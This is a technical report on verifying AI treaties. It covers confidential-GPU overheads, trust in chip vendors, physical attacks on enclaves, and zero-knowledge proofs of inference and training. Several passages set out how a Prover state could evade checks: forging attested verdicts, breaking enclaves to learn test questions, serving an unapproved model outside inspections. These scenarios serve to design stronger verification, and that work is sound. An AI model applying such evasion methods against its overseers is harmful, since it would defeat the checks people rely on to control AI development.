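Confidential mode hardly affects the calculations within a GPU. Yin and Wang (2026) found in *The Serialized Bridge* that matrix multiplication, the main operation in a language model, ran at 99.8% of its normal speed on Nvidia's B300. The delays arise when data or commands pass between chips and must be encrypted. Asad and Grunseid found that each command from the processor to a GPU took about 12 microseconds longer. A widely used program for running language models issued about 185 commands for each step of text generation, which added more than 2 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5. In a simplified test, confidential mode made each step 141% slower when the commands were sent separately, but 4% slower when the GPU replayed them as one recorded sequence.

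Software therefore makes a large difference to how much confidential computing slows a finished model. With adjusted software, Asad and Grunseid lost only 1.5% of throughput on a model with 229 billion parameters spread over four GPUs, and about 3% over eight. With standard software, a small model on one GPU lost between 34% and 39%. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* (2026) reports losses of 1.0% to 7.5% for a model with 397 billion parameters on B300s, while Yin and Wang report 13% to 27% on Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200 and B300. Verma and Drean (2026), two Tinfoil employees, found in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* that each new word fragment took between 1% longer and more than twice as long to generate. The slowdown was worst on a lightly loaded server with standard software.

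In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested an older H100 rented from Google. They found that turning protection off raised throughput by 17.7% for a model with 7 billion parameters and by 21.1% for one with 30 billion. They work for Anonym, which Mozilla owns. The other figures come from companies with a stake in confidential computing, though those figures include the least flattering results. All of these tests measured only speed. Asad and Grunseid assumed the protection worked, and Wang and colleagues had switched off Secure Boot, one of the start-up checks.

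Training initially appeared to slow down much more. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that training on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average when the traffic between them was encrypted. Nvidia had not yet released the drivers needed to test several GPUs in confidential mode, so the researchers wrote their own encryption code. During each training step, the GPUs exchange corrections to the weights. The largest model, GPT-2 XL, needed 142 separate rounds of exchange per step, and each round required several encryptions and checks on every GPU. Sending the corrections in fewer, larger batches removed most of the delay.

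Nvidia's own multi-GPU systems are much faster than this emulation. Nvidia removed the encryption between GPUs in servers with eight H100s or H200s to improve performance. Blackwell chips encrypt those links with little loss of bandwidth. The table shows how long a 100-day job would take in confidential mode, based on the published training results.

| Training job | Hardware | 100 days become |
|---|---|---|
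| GPT-2 XL, default settings (Lee and colleagues) | 4 GPUs, emulated encryption | 4,160 days |
| GPT-2 XL, larger batches (Lee and colleagues) | 4 GPUs, emulated encryption | 303 days |
| Gemma, 31 billion parameters, all weights (Verma and Drean) | 8 H200s | 122 days |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters, all weights (Verma and Drean) | 8 B300s | 127 days |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters, a small set of added weights (Verma and Drean) | 8 B300s | 142 days |
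| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit arithmetic (Asad and Grunseid) | 8 B200s | 113 days |
| 41 billion parameters, 8-bit arithmetic (Asad and Grunseid) | 8 B200s | 124 days |

All these jobs ran on a single server, while 16,384 GPUs fill 2,048 servers of eight. Linking the servers could slow training considerably. Asad and Grunseid explain that a GPU in confidential mode can no longer exchange data directly with the network card, so the data has to pass through the processor over an encrypted path that carries about 10 gigabytes a second. They did not measure how much this would slow down training across servers. Newer hardware should help. According to VentureBeat, Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts every link among 72 GPUs and 36 processors. A run on 16,384 GPUs would still need 228 of these racks. The overhead is therefore fairly well known for repeating samples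 on one server, but not for putting an entire frontier training run inside enclaves.

The links between H100s are left unencrypted for speed, so their safety depends on nobody interfering with them. A commercial data centre can promise this to its customers more credibly than a Prover can promise it to a rival. Confidential mode also disables some of the GPU's timing and profiling tools, because their readings could leak secrets. A Verifier might have wanted those readings to check how much work the GPUs had done.

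### Products and prototypes

The commercial services protect users from the company that runs the model. A closer parallel to a treaty is an Nvidia reference design for AI companies that want to run their secret models in a customer's own data centre. The customer might want to copy the weights, and the AI company relies on the enclave to prevent it. A Verifier would likewise depend on a chip in a building that someone else controls. But the AI company can choose its customers and sue them for breach of contract, and a customer who wants to steal a model has far fewer resources than a state.

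No product yet delivers a treaty verdict. The closest is a research prototype that tests a secret model with secret questions, described in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025). The model's developer and the auditor each check the enclave's attestation before sending it anything. The developer then uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted questions and a marking program. The enclave runs the test in an isolated area, so neither the model nor the marking program can interfere with the measurements. It signs a single overall score together with hashes of the model, the questions and the program, and publishes the result in a public log. Later, users can get a signed statement with each answer confirming that the answer came from the model that received that score.

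The same steps would let a Verifier test for dangerous abilities without showing the Prover its questions. They would also help check compliance with a rule that only tested models may be deployed, since the hash would link the deployed model to the tested one.

Schnabl and colleagues tried this with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on enclaves rented from Amazon. They ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests of general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversation. These enclaves had no GPU and little memory, so the team compressed the model's weights. The compressed model got 51.4% of the knowledge questions right, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU. It produced 1.84 word fragments a second, against 202 on the GPU. Processing 100,000 fragments cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on an ordinary processor and $0.12 on the GPU.

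Most of that overhead came from running without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected that a version on confidential GPUs might need about five times the resources of ordinary processing, and the 2026 measurements suggest it could need far less. Compression is a subtler problem. The enclave can certify that a small model came from a particular larger one, but the larger model may still score differently, and a Verifier looking for dangerous abilities would want to test the model that the Prover actually uses.

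### Keys made by the vendor

Nvidia fuses a private signing key into each GPU during manufacture and says the key is never exposed to software. Nvidia vouches for these keys, as Intel and AMD do for the keys in their processors. Any of these companies could also vouch for a fake key and use it to sign "compliant" for a program that had never run. In Nvidia's standard arrangement, an Nvidia service also checks the GPU's report against a list of approved software, so a Verifier who used that service would be relying on Nvidia both to vouch for the key and to check the report.

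How much this matters depends on the vendor's nationality. A vendor in the Prover's country is mainly a threat to soundness. If the United States is the Prover, Chinese inspectors would have to believe that Washington had not pressed Intel or Nvidia to certify a false report. A vendor in the Verifier's country is mainly a threat to secrecy. If China is the Prover and uses the same chips, American inspectors have less reason to doubt the verdict, but China has to consider whether the chips contain a hidden way to leak its secrets. Chinese regulators have already voiced this suspicion about Nvidia.

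The Prover can greatly limit a leak by disconnecting the server from every network and passing only the signed report to the Verifier. A rigged chip might still hide data in the report, but not much would fit. The weights of a model with 405 billion parameters take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so smuggling them out would take more than 300 million reports of 2,355 bytes. A single report could hold a few secret numbers, such as the size of the model, so the Prover would also want to limit how many reports it hands over. The Verifier has no comparable protection against a false signature, because a good forgery looks the same as a genuine report.

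These doubts would be hard to settle by inspecting the chips. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, and its buyers cannot see how Nvidia designed it or follow it through the factory. Baker and colleagues list checking a scan of a chip's layout against the published design as an open research problem. The software built into the chips is closed too. Verma and Drean found that on Blackwell the extra delay for each command roughly doubled when they went from one GPU to several. They could not explain this and thought that only Nvidia could. If a company that runs these chips every day cannot explain a delay it can plainly measure, an inspector is unlikely to find a deliberately hidden function.

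### A chip in the Prover's building

Chip makers designed enclaves mainly to resist software attacks, for example by a dishonest administrator at a cloud company. Commercial data centres rely on locked cages and cameras to deter physical tampering. Under a treaty, the Prover owns the cages and cameras, may have had the chips for months before the first inspection, and can call on its intelligence services and pressure its suppliers.

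In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers defeated the enclaves in current Intel and AMD processors. Both companies responded that the products are not meant to resist such physical attacks. That is a reasonable answer to a cloud customer who trusts the data centre's guards, but it leaves a treaty Verifier unprotected against the attacks it cares about most.

A cheating Prover would break into an enclave to be able to sign a verdict without running the check, not to read its own records, which it already has. If the enclave also contained the Verifier's test questions, a break-in would reveal those too, and the Prover could train its model to give harmless answers to them.

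Vendors can fix some flaws with updates, and each attestation includes the version of the built-in software, so a Verifier can refuse reports from versions with known weaknesses. But the Verifier would still have to ask whether each verdict it had already accepted from the affected chips was genuine, possibly years after the training runs ended, whereas a cloud customer who learns of a flaw can move its data and keep working.

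### Guards and several vendors

One response is to keep the checking server in a room that both sides guard. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes a larger version, a data centre that both sides have verified and that can run private computations, along with simple verification devices in ordinary data centres. It concludes that, with a serious effort, states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years. If the Verifier only wants to check logs and repeat samples of training, the guarded room might need only a few servers.

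The verdict also has to be tied to that room. Otherwise the Prover could take another chip of the same model, defeat its protection in a laboratory and use it to sign a verdict. Russinovich and colleagues suggest that a verifier accept reports only from listed processors in a data centre it trusts. A chip elsewhere would then be useless to the Prover unless the vendor helped forge a listed chip's identity. However, guards cannot tell whether someone altered a listed chip before it arrived. The Prover also takes a new risk by bringing its weights and data into a place where foreign inspectors work, so it would presumably want to search everyone who left.

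Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compares the problem to the IAEA's work and argues that equipment should make tampering evident rather than try to make it impossible. That could deter a covert adversary if tampering leaves a trace. It helps less against a vendor that keeps copies of its keys, because the chips would show no sign of the copying.

Using chips from several vendors addresses the problem of keys more directly. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on different makers' enclaves and letting each party decide which attestation to believe. In the training example, the Prover would submit the same four records to each machine, and the Merkle root would show that every machine had received the same set. The Verifier would accept the result only if every machine signed "compliant".

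This makes false verdicts less likely but leaks more likely, because a single compromised enclave can leak the secrets. Suppose each of three enclaves has an independent 5% chance of being compromised. The chance that all three are compromised is about 1 in 8,000, so a forged verdict is very unlikely, but the chance that at least one is compromised rises to 14%. The Prover could reduce the risk of leaks by isolating the machines and controlling what leaves the room.

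The calculation also assumes that the failures are independent, and with today's suppliers they might not be. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so one government could pressure all three. Gloria Z thinks relying only on vendors from the same country is probably unacceptable. A useful set would have to include a chip that China trusts and one that the United States trusts. Cankaya would instead control the movement of information so that the two sides need no mutually trusted chip.

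### Open designs and new chips

Openly published chip designs are a longer-term answer. The OpenTitan and Caliptra projects develop such designs for a root of trust, the small circuit that checks a computer's software as it starts and certifies it. Open designs are already used in commercial products, including Chromebook laptops. American and Chinese engineers could look for weaknesses in the same design, much as both sides would study the checking program. They would still need to confirm that the factory had followed the design, but a root of trust would give them far less to check than a whole GPU.

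A root of trust could also work without a key from the vendor. Gloria Z mentions physically unclonable functions, which derive a chip's identity from tiny, random manufacturing differences. The vendor would then have no master list of keys to misuse, but both sides would have to register the chips together at the start and trust the circuit that reads the differences.

An open root of trust covers only part of the server. It can confirm that the GPU loaded the agreed software, but the GPU's own circuits, which do the arithmetic, remain closed. Scher and Thiergart expect that a fast processor both sides trust will be difficult to design, and they cite OpenTitan as one of the few precedents. Baker and colleagues call for thoroughly examined open designs for secure start-up, confidential computing and protection against tampering. They add that the makers of leading AI chips would then have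 to adopt these designs.

Researchers have also proposed new hardware that would count operations directly, which would make logs harder to fake. Ansari compares three designs. The cheapest would adapt counters that H100s already contain, but Nvidia built these for finding faults, and the chip's built-in software can access them. Another would spread about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would take up less than 1% of an H100. They would stop the chip once it had used up a licensed number of operations, but no single sealed boundary would protect them all. The third would put a separate "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure to monitor everything that goes in or out. That is easier to protect, but one successful attack on it would defeat the whole system, and nobody has published an estimate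 of how much it would slow the chip down. Ansari found no working prototype of on-chip metering.

Scher and Thiergart think it would take one to three years to add a secure processor and enclosure to existing chips or servers, and two to five years to introduce new chips in sufficient numbers. Ansari cites an earlier, longer estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to become widespread, for a total of five and a half to eight years. On that schedule, work that began at the end of 2026 would finish between 2032 and 2034. Ansari also warns that the plan depends on a few companies continuing to make nearly all advanced AI chips, and that their dominance may end before the work is finished.

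## Proving what a language model computed

A treaty that relied on zero-knowledge proofs would not have to wait for new hardware, because the proofs do not need trusted chips. However, making a proof takes extra computing. Since 2024, researchers have greatly reduced the extra computing needed to prove inference (running a finished model). An inference proof shows that the model behind a given cryptographic commitment produces a given reply to a given prompt.

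Most of these researchers have commercial customers in mind. Someone who pays to use a model over the internet cannot tell whether the hosting company has swapped in a cheaper one. A treaty Verifier would have the same doubt about a model that a rival state says it is using.

### Rewriting the model as equations

The Prover must first turn the model into a circuit, which *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) defines as a set of arithmetic operations with a public input, a secret input and an output. For a language model, the public input is the prompt and the reply, and the secret input is the weights and every intermediate value. The output is zero only if all of these are consistent with each other. The numbers belong to a finite field, so they wrap round at a fixed prime p, much as the counters in the 2012 warhead test did at 8.

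*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses arithmetic in which numbers wrap round to zero at the prime 2,130,706,433. A cheat could exploit this, because an equation can hold after the numbers wrap round even though it is false for ordinary whole numbers. Solberg's system therefore limits the size of every value so that no sum can reach the prime. For example, adding up 32,768 products of two 8-bit numbers gives at most about 530 million.

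The whole proof then goes roughly as follows.

1. The Prover converts the weights to whole numbers and gives the Verifier a commitment to them. It does this once for each model.
2. It runs the model on the prompt and works out every intermediate value. For a text of 16,384 tokens, Solberg counts about 600 billion of them. They would fill several terabytes, so the software recalculates them one layer at a time instead of storing them.
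3. It commits to these values as well.
4. It works backwards from the reply to the prompt and proves that each layer's output follows from its input.
5. It opens the commitments at a few random points to show that the values in the proof are the committed ones.

Step 4 uses one technique for matrix multiplication and another for almost everything else.

### Sumcheck

Each entry in the product of two matrices is a long sum of products. The sumcheck protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992, lets the Verifier check such a sum without adding it up. Suppose a layer multiplies the weights 2, 1, 3 and 5 by the inputs 1, 2, 2 and 4, and the Prover claims the products add up to 30. The two sides arrange the numbers in a grid.

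| | Weights, column 0 | Weights, column 1 | Inputs, column 0 | Inputs, column 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Row 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

They then extend each column in a straight line to rows that do not exist. The weights in column 0 go from 2 to 3, so the weight in row X is 2 + X. The other three columns become 1 + 4X, 1 + X and 2 + 2X.

1. The Prover adds up the products in row X and sends the formula: (2 + X)(1 + X) + (1 + 4X)(2 + 2X) = 4 + 13X + 9X².
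2. The Verifier checks that row 0 gives 4 and row 1 gives 26, which makes 30. It then picks a row at random, say row 3, where the formula gives 124.
3. In row 3 the weights are 5 and 13 and the inputs are 4 and 8. The Prover extends these to column Y and sends the formula for their product: (5 + 8Y)(4 + 4Y) = 20 + 52Y + 32Y².
4. The Verifier checks that columns 0 and 1 give 20 and 104, which makes 124. It picks a random column, say column 2, where the formula gives 252.
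5. The Prover opens its commitments at row 3, column 2. The weight there is 21 and the input is 12. Since 21 × 12 = 252, the Verifier accepts.

A Prover who claimed 31 could not send the true formula, because its values for rows 0 and 1 add up to 30. It might instead send 4 + 14X + 9X², whose values for those rows add up to 31. But for row 3 this formula gives 127 instead of the correct 124, so the Prover would have to send another false formula to defend the 127. At the end it would be defending a number such as 258, while the commitments would still give 252.

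Two different formulas of this type agree at no more than two values of X, so a false one survives a round only if the Verifier happens to pick one of those values. In Solberg's system, the Verifier picks from about 2^124 values. Each extra round doubles the length of the sum the protocol can handle, so a typical sum from the model Solberg tested, with 5,120 terms, needs only 13 rounds. The Verifier can also check an entire matrix product by taking a random combination of its rows and columns, which leaves a single sum to check.

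The example above is sound but not zero-knowledge, because the formulas and the final 21 and 12 depend on secret numbers. A zero-knowledge version masks them with random values. Solberg has not built one yet, and calculates that about 19,000 proofs from the current system would reveal enough to reconstruct all the weights. For now, the system is suitable for auditing published models but not a state's secret ones.

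### Lookup tables

A language model applies functions such as exponentials and square roots between its matrix multiplications. *NanoZK* (2026) lists these among the operations that are hard to turn directly into a circuit. *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024) shows that splitting each number into binary digits works for simple cases, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The more general solution is a public table of every permitted input and its output. The Prover then shows that every input-output pair it used is in the table.

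One way to show this, called LogUp, turns each lookup into a fraction. Suppose the table contains 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the model looked up 3, 3 and 7. Then, for any number Z,

1/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 7) = 2/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 7).

The left side has a fraction for each lookup. The right side has one for each table entry that the model used, multiplied by the number of times the Prover says it used that entry. If the Prover had added a 4, the left side would also contain 1/(Z − 4), which no set of counts on the right could match. The two sides would differ for almost every Z, so the Verifier only has to test one random Z. In a real system, each entry is an input and an output that the protocol merges into one number.

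A cheat could also exploit the wrapping by using the same false entry exactly p times, because its fractions would then add up to p/(Z − 4), which is zero in this arithmetic. For the 16,384-token text, Solberg's proof makes 720 billion lookups, hundreds of times more than p, so the system splits them into 726 batches, each with fewer than p lookups.

### Progress since 2024

In *ZKML* (2024), Chen, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compiled models into circuits for a general-purpose proof system and took about an hour to prove one run of a model with 81 million parameters. Later that year, Sun, Li and Zhang published zkLLM, which uses sumcheck and lookups designed for language models. It proved a run of a 13-billion-parameter model on 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds on one A100. The proof hides the weights and is under 200 kilobytes.

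Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the run itself needed

2 × 13 × 10^9 × 2,048 ≈ 5.3 × 10^13 operations.

An A100 can perform about 3.1×10^14 operations a second at its peak. At half that speed, the run would take a third of a second, so proving it took about 2,400 times as long as running it would.

Text generation looked even slower to prove. *TopLoc* (2025) estimated that proving a 2,000-token reply with earlier methods would take about 23 days, or roughly 1,000 seconds per token, which seems to assume a separate proof for each token. Newer systems cover the whole reply with a single proof. The Prover runs the prompt and finished reply through the model together, and the proof confirms that each token is the one the model would have chosen at that point. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* lists a system called DeepProve that proves up to 174 tokens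 a minute this way on an ordinary server, though only for GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters. *zkGPT* reports a proving time of 21.8 seconds per run for the same model.

In February 2026, Pal, Zahran and colleagues still considered zero-knowledge proofs infeasible for large models in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*. That November, the AI company Anthropic introduced FlashProve, which it built with academic collaborators, in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). FlashProve proves runs of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion of them for each token. Solberg's system appeared in the same month. The table combines Solberg's figures with those from Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). FlashProve ran on one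 H100, and Solberg's system on one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000.

| System and model | Parameters used per token | Tokens | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time | Hides weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | 16 billion | 24 texts of 1,024 | 223 s | 19 MB per text | 17–21 s per text | Yes |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 32.5 billion | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 141 MB | 19 s | No |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 32.5 billion | 16,384 | 398 s | 362 MB | 40 s | No |
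| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.3 billion | 4,096 | 84.7 s | 111 MB | 20 s | No |

FlashProve is the better guide for a treaty because it hides the weights. Running the model on its 24 texts, which contain 24,576 tokens, takes about 7.9×10^14 operations. An H100 at half its peak speed would need 1.6 seconds, so proving takes about 140 times as much GPU time as running the model, compared with 2,400 times for zkLLM. Real servers seldom reach half of peak speed, so the measured gap is smaller. Pogorelec reports an overhead of about 72 times per GPU compared with a commercial-style server, or 94 times under the heaviest load. Solberg's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as running the model with Solberg's own software, and about 90 times as long as running it with a faster standard program. At rental prices, a proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents.

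These figures depend on proving many tokens together. *Maverick* (2026) reports that FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds to prove a single 1,024-token text, but about nine seconds per text in a batch of 24. FlashProve also takes 39 minutes to commit to the model, but that commitment covers about 16 million requests.

Part of the improvement since zkLLM comes from newer chips. Solberg's GPU has 3.5 times as many cores as an A100. Much of the rest comes from computing with smaller numbers. zkLLM uses numbers about 256 bits long, which a processor has to multiply in many pieces, while FlashProve uses 64-bit numbers and Solberg's system uses 31-bit numbers. Both newer systems also build their commitments from hashes, which makes their proofs larger, but a treaty inspector could easily handle a few hundred megabytes.

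The start-up Attestable has announced 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100. Adjusted for the number of parameters used, that is close to the 110 tokens a second that FlashProve reaches in batches of 24. Attestable labels its figures as alpha results, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

None of these systems has proved a run of a model like the 405-billion-parameter one in the training example, which uses all its parameters for every token. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of parameters used, proving 1,024 tokens at FlashProve's batch rate would take about four minutes on one H100. Proving a thousand test prompts of that length would take the same chip less than three days. Proving every reply from a busy service would be far too expensive, but proving one in a thousand, chosen at random, would add only about 10% to the service's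 computing bill.

### Whole numbers and floating-point numbers

AI chips normally use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest, so the result depends on the order of the steps. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A GPU may change the order of the steps depending on how many users it is serving, so the same model and prompt can give slightly different results.

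A circuit needs one definite answer, so most provers replace the model with a whole-number approximation and prove the approximation's computation instead. On a standard set of Wikipedia text, Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's version of Llama 4 differed from the original at 6.8% of positions in one set of text and 9.4% in another. Once one token differs, everything after it can differ. If a reply were as hard to predict as the Wikipedia text, and each position were independent, Solberg's version would match the original for 20 tokens in a row about 5% of the time.

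A Prover therefore has to deploy the whole-number version rather than run its usual software and attach a proof to the reply afterwards. The loss in performance seems acceptable. Solberg's version scored 81.8% on a general-knowledge test, against 83.2% for the original. It generated text as fast as a standard 8-bit version when serving one user, and at 79% of that version's speed when serving 32. But a treaty would have to require the switch, because otherwise a state could produce proofs about the whole-number model while using a different one.

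Other researchers are trying to prove the floating-point calculation itself. According to *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (2026), Bitan and colleagues extended sumcheck to real and complex numbers. In the grid example, any mismatch exposed the cheat, but with rounded numbers the Verifier has to accept small mismatches. A false formula can therefore pass wherever it comes close to the true one, which may be over a whole range of values. Bitan and colleagues prove limits on how large that range can be. The 2026 paper does a similar analysis for proofs that work back through a calculation layer by layer, as inference proofs do.

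*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) takes a more practical approach that leaves the model's normal software unchanged. In trials with five models, its checks did not wrongly reject any of 1.85 million blocks of matrix multiplication. A proof for a much smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, took 450 seconds of GPU time, and Song has not finished showing that this version is zero-knowledge. Another system, ZIP, handles high-precision floating-point numbers directly, according to the reference list in *Range-Arithmetic* (2025).

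### The model's architecture

A proof can hide all of a model's weights and still reveal its architecture. The Verifier has to know which equations it is checking, and these normally depend on the number of layers and the size of each matrix. For Qwen2.5-32B, the Verifier would learn that the model has 64 layers with a width of 5,120, along with a few other dimensions. Anyone with these figures can calculate that the model has roughly 33 billion weights.

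Under a treaty, disclosing a model's size can also reveal a limit on how much data it was trained on. Suppose the Verifier learned that the model in the training example has 405 billion parameters and also received proof that its training stayed under 10^26 operations. At six operations per parameter per token, it could conclude that the developer used no more than 41 trillion tokens of data. A state might also want to keep a military model's architecture secret, especially if it included a new design. An enclave avoids both problems because the checking program can read the architecture as part of its encrypted input.

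*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) finds that many proof systems for machine learning reveal the model's architecture. It also describes some that hide it, including for image-recognition networks, but these need more complicated equations and lose many of the shortcuts that make provers fast. Song's system conceals weights, hidden prompts and hidden reasoning, but it fixes the model's rough dimensions, and Song leaves hiding the differences between architectures to future work. A cruder solution is for both sides to agree on a maximum size and the Prover to pad its model with zeros up to that limit, though proving the padding would take extra computation.

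### Which treaty rules this suits

Inference proofs are best suited to checking compliance with a rule that a state may deploy only approved models. Pogorelec points out that outside evaluators currently can't confirm that the model they tested is the one a company serves to its users. With inference proofs, the Prover would register a commitment to the model before the test and prove that the test answers came from it. Later, the Verifier would ask for proofs of some of the deployed system's replies and check them against the same commitment. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with requirements to slow the pace of AI development.

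These proofs could also support a test for dangerous abilities. Unlike with an enclave, the Prover would see the Verifier's questions. But it would already have committed to the model's weights, so it could no longer train the model to give harmless answers to those questions. The Verifier would need new questions for the next model.

How much a proof guarantees depends on the exact statement it proves. By default, a FlashProve proof confirms only the token that follows the text. An optional setting covers every token in a stored reply, but the test is looser than requiring each to be the model's first choice. The Prover could also cut off a reply before the dangerous part and present it as complete. Solberg's proofs cover the whole reply and the rule for when it ends. When the model chooses tokens partly at random, these proofs also fix the random numbers with a value that the Verifier supplies,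 so the Prover can't keep trying until it gets a harmless answer. The Prover could still refuse to answer and hope for a better value next time, so Solberg advises counting refusals.

Showing that a data centre runs only the approved model is much harder. A Prover could keep the approved model for inspections and use another for everything else. To catch this, the Verifier would have to choose replies from the system's real traffic, which requires a trustworthy record of that traffic, such as one from a network tap. In both Solberg's and FlashProve's designs, the Verifier also sees the prompts and replies, and the Prover might object to showing real ones from a military system.

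An inference proof can't establish that the training run stayed under 10^26 operations, because the same finished weights could have come from a short run or a long one. Enforcing the cap requires a proof about the training itself.

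## Proving that a whole training run obeyed a limit

Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early study of AI treaty verification, judged that cryptographic proofs of training could not efficiently handle long sequences of updates to models with billions of parameters. Two years later, Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that proving a run would take roughly 500,000 times as much computing as the run itself. The training run in the example would occupy its 16,384 chips for 27 days at full speed, and proving it would occupy the same chips for about 37,000 years.

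The proposal that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues published in June 2026 would add an estimated 2–10% to the cost of training. Most of the saving over a full proof comes from proving only a random sample of the run, although the Prover would still commit to a record of all of it. This guarantee is weaker, but it may be strong enough for a cap on total operations.

### One proved step

A training step has three parts. In the forward pass, the model predicts each next token in a batch of text. In the backward pass, the software works back through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the errors. Finally, it updates the weights. An inference proof covers only the forward pass, which is about a third of the computing. Each step also starts from the weights the previous step produced. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* points out that training often involves random choices, which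 a proof must also account for.

The first proofs of training dealt with very small models. Kaizen, introduced in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), extends its proof after each training step, so nobody has to fix the length of the run in advance. But *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that each step takes about 15 minutes to prove for VGG-11, a small image-recognition network.

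In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved training steps for language models with up to 13 billion parameters. Their system, since renamed VeriLoRA, covers fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. For the largest model, proving one step on one piece of text took 249 seconds on one A100, plus 554 seconds to make the commitments. Checking the proof took less than four seconds. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the prover allocated about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and it could run on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the software handled one layer at a time.

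*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* says that proving a fine-tuning step with VeriLoRA takes about 1,000 times as long as running the step. It also lists a newer system, VFT, that proves a fine-tuning step in 17 to 31 seconds on two to four GPUs, but it doesn't give the size of the model. If a full training run could be proved at VeriLoRA's ratio, proving the example run would still occupy all 16,384 chips for 73 years.

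Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove every backward pass of a large language model, so they instead prove how well the finished model predicts some test text. The Prover commits to the weights before the Verifier chooses the text. The work this proof requires doesn't depend on how long training took. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. This could support a rule about what a model is able to do, but the score doesn't show how many operations training used, so checking a cap on operations requires evidence about the training run.

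### Proving a random sample

*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes two earlier systems, zkMLaaS and VeriML, that prove only randomly chosen steps of a training run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues adapt this idea to a model with 405 billion parameters and add a witness outside the Prover's machines. In the example, their protocol would go roughly as follows.

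1. Before training, the Prover publishes a commitment to the dataset, the starting weights and a secret training specification. The specification lists every operation in a training step, down to the order of the additions. The Prover also publishes a promise to stay under 10^26 operations. The Verifier, for its part, commits to a secret random seed.
2. The Verifier picks random items from the committed dataset. The Prover runs one training step on them and proves that it followed the specification. This "genesis proof" ties the specification to a program that actually runs.
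3. During training, the Prover's chips hash six sets of intermediate results in each of the model's 126 layers at every step. The Prover publishes the hashes in a chain, in which each link depends on the one before. Devices on the network separately hash the traffic between servers.
4. When training ends, the Verifier signs the last link, which freezes the record. Only then does it reveal the seed, which determines the steps, layers and individual numbers to check.
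5. The Prover reloads the stored weights for each chosen step, repeats the step on its own GPUs and passes the relevant numbers to a zkVM.
6. The zkVM runs a public checking program on those numbers and produces a proof of about 200 kilobytes.

Suppose the seed selects one number from the output of a matrix multiplication. In this model, the number might be a sum of 16,384 products. The Prover supplies the inputs and weights used to compute it, and the program checks that they match the published hashes. The program then recomputes the sum and compares the result with the committed output. If the number was also sent to another server, the program checks that it appears at the right place in the network device's record.

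Redoing the sum takes the most computation, because each multiplication and addition takes about 90 equations inside the zkVM. Checking all 33.5 million outputs of a typical matrix multiplication on 2,048 tokens would take about 5×10^13 equations, while checking a sample of 4,605 takes about 7×10^9. With sampling throughout, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that 1,024 GPUs could prove a step in about seven hours for $14,000.

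That estimate assumes 2,048 tokens per step. The costing also assumes 100,000 steps, so a run on 15.6 trillion tokens would process about 156 million tokens per step across the whole cluster, about 76,000 times as many. The Verifier would therefore have to sample within steps as well, or require much larger proofs.

### The running total

The proof of each sampled step also includes a running total of operations. The program calculates the number of operations in a step from the specification, adds it to the previous total and checks that the sum is no higher than the cap. In the example, 100,000 steps of 3.8×10^20 operations each bring the total to 3.8×10^25. If the Prover kept going, step 263,158 would take the total over the cap of 10^26, and no valid proof of that step could exist.

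The total is calculated from the declared design, not measured by a meter on the chips. It is only as reliable as the evidence that the chips ran that design and nothing else. The samples and the network record must provide that evidence.

Another problem is privacy. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues make the running total public, so the Verifier would see the 3.8×10^25 figure that the Prover wanted to hide. Putting the total inside a commitment and proving only that it was under the cap should fix this with little extra computation.

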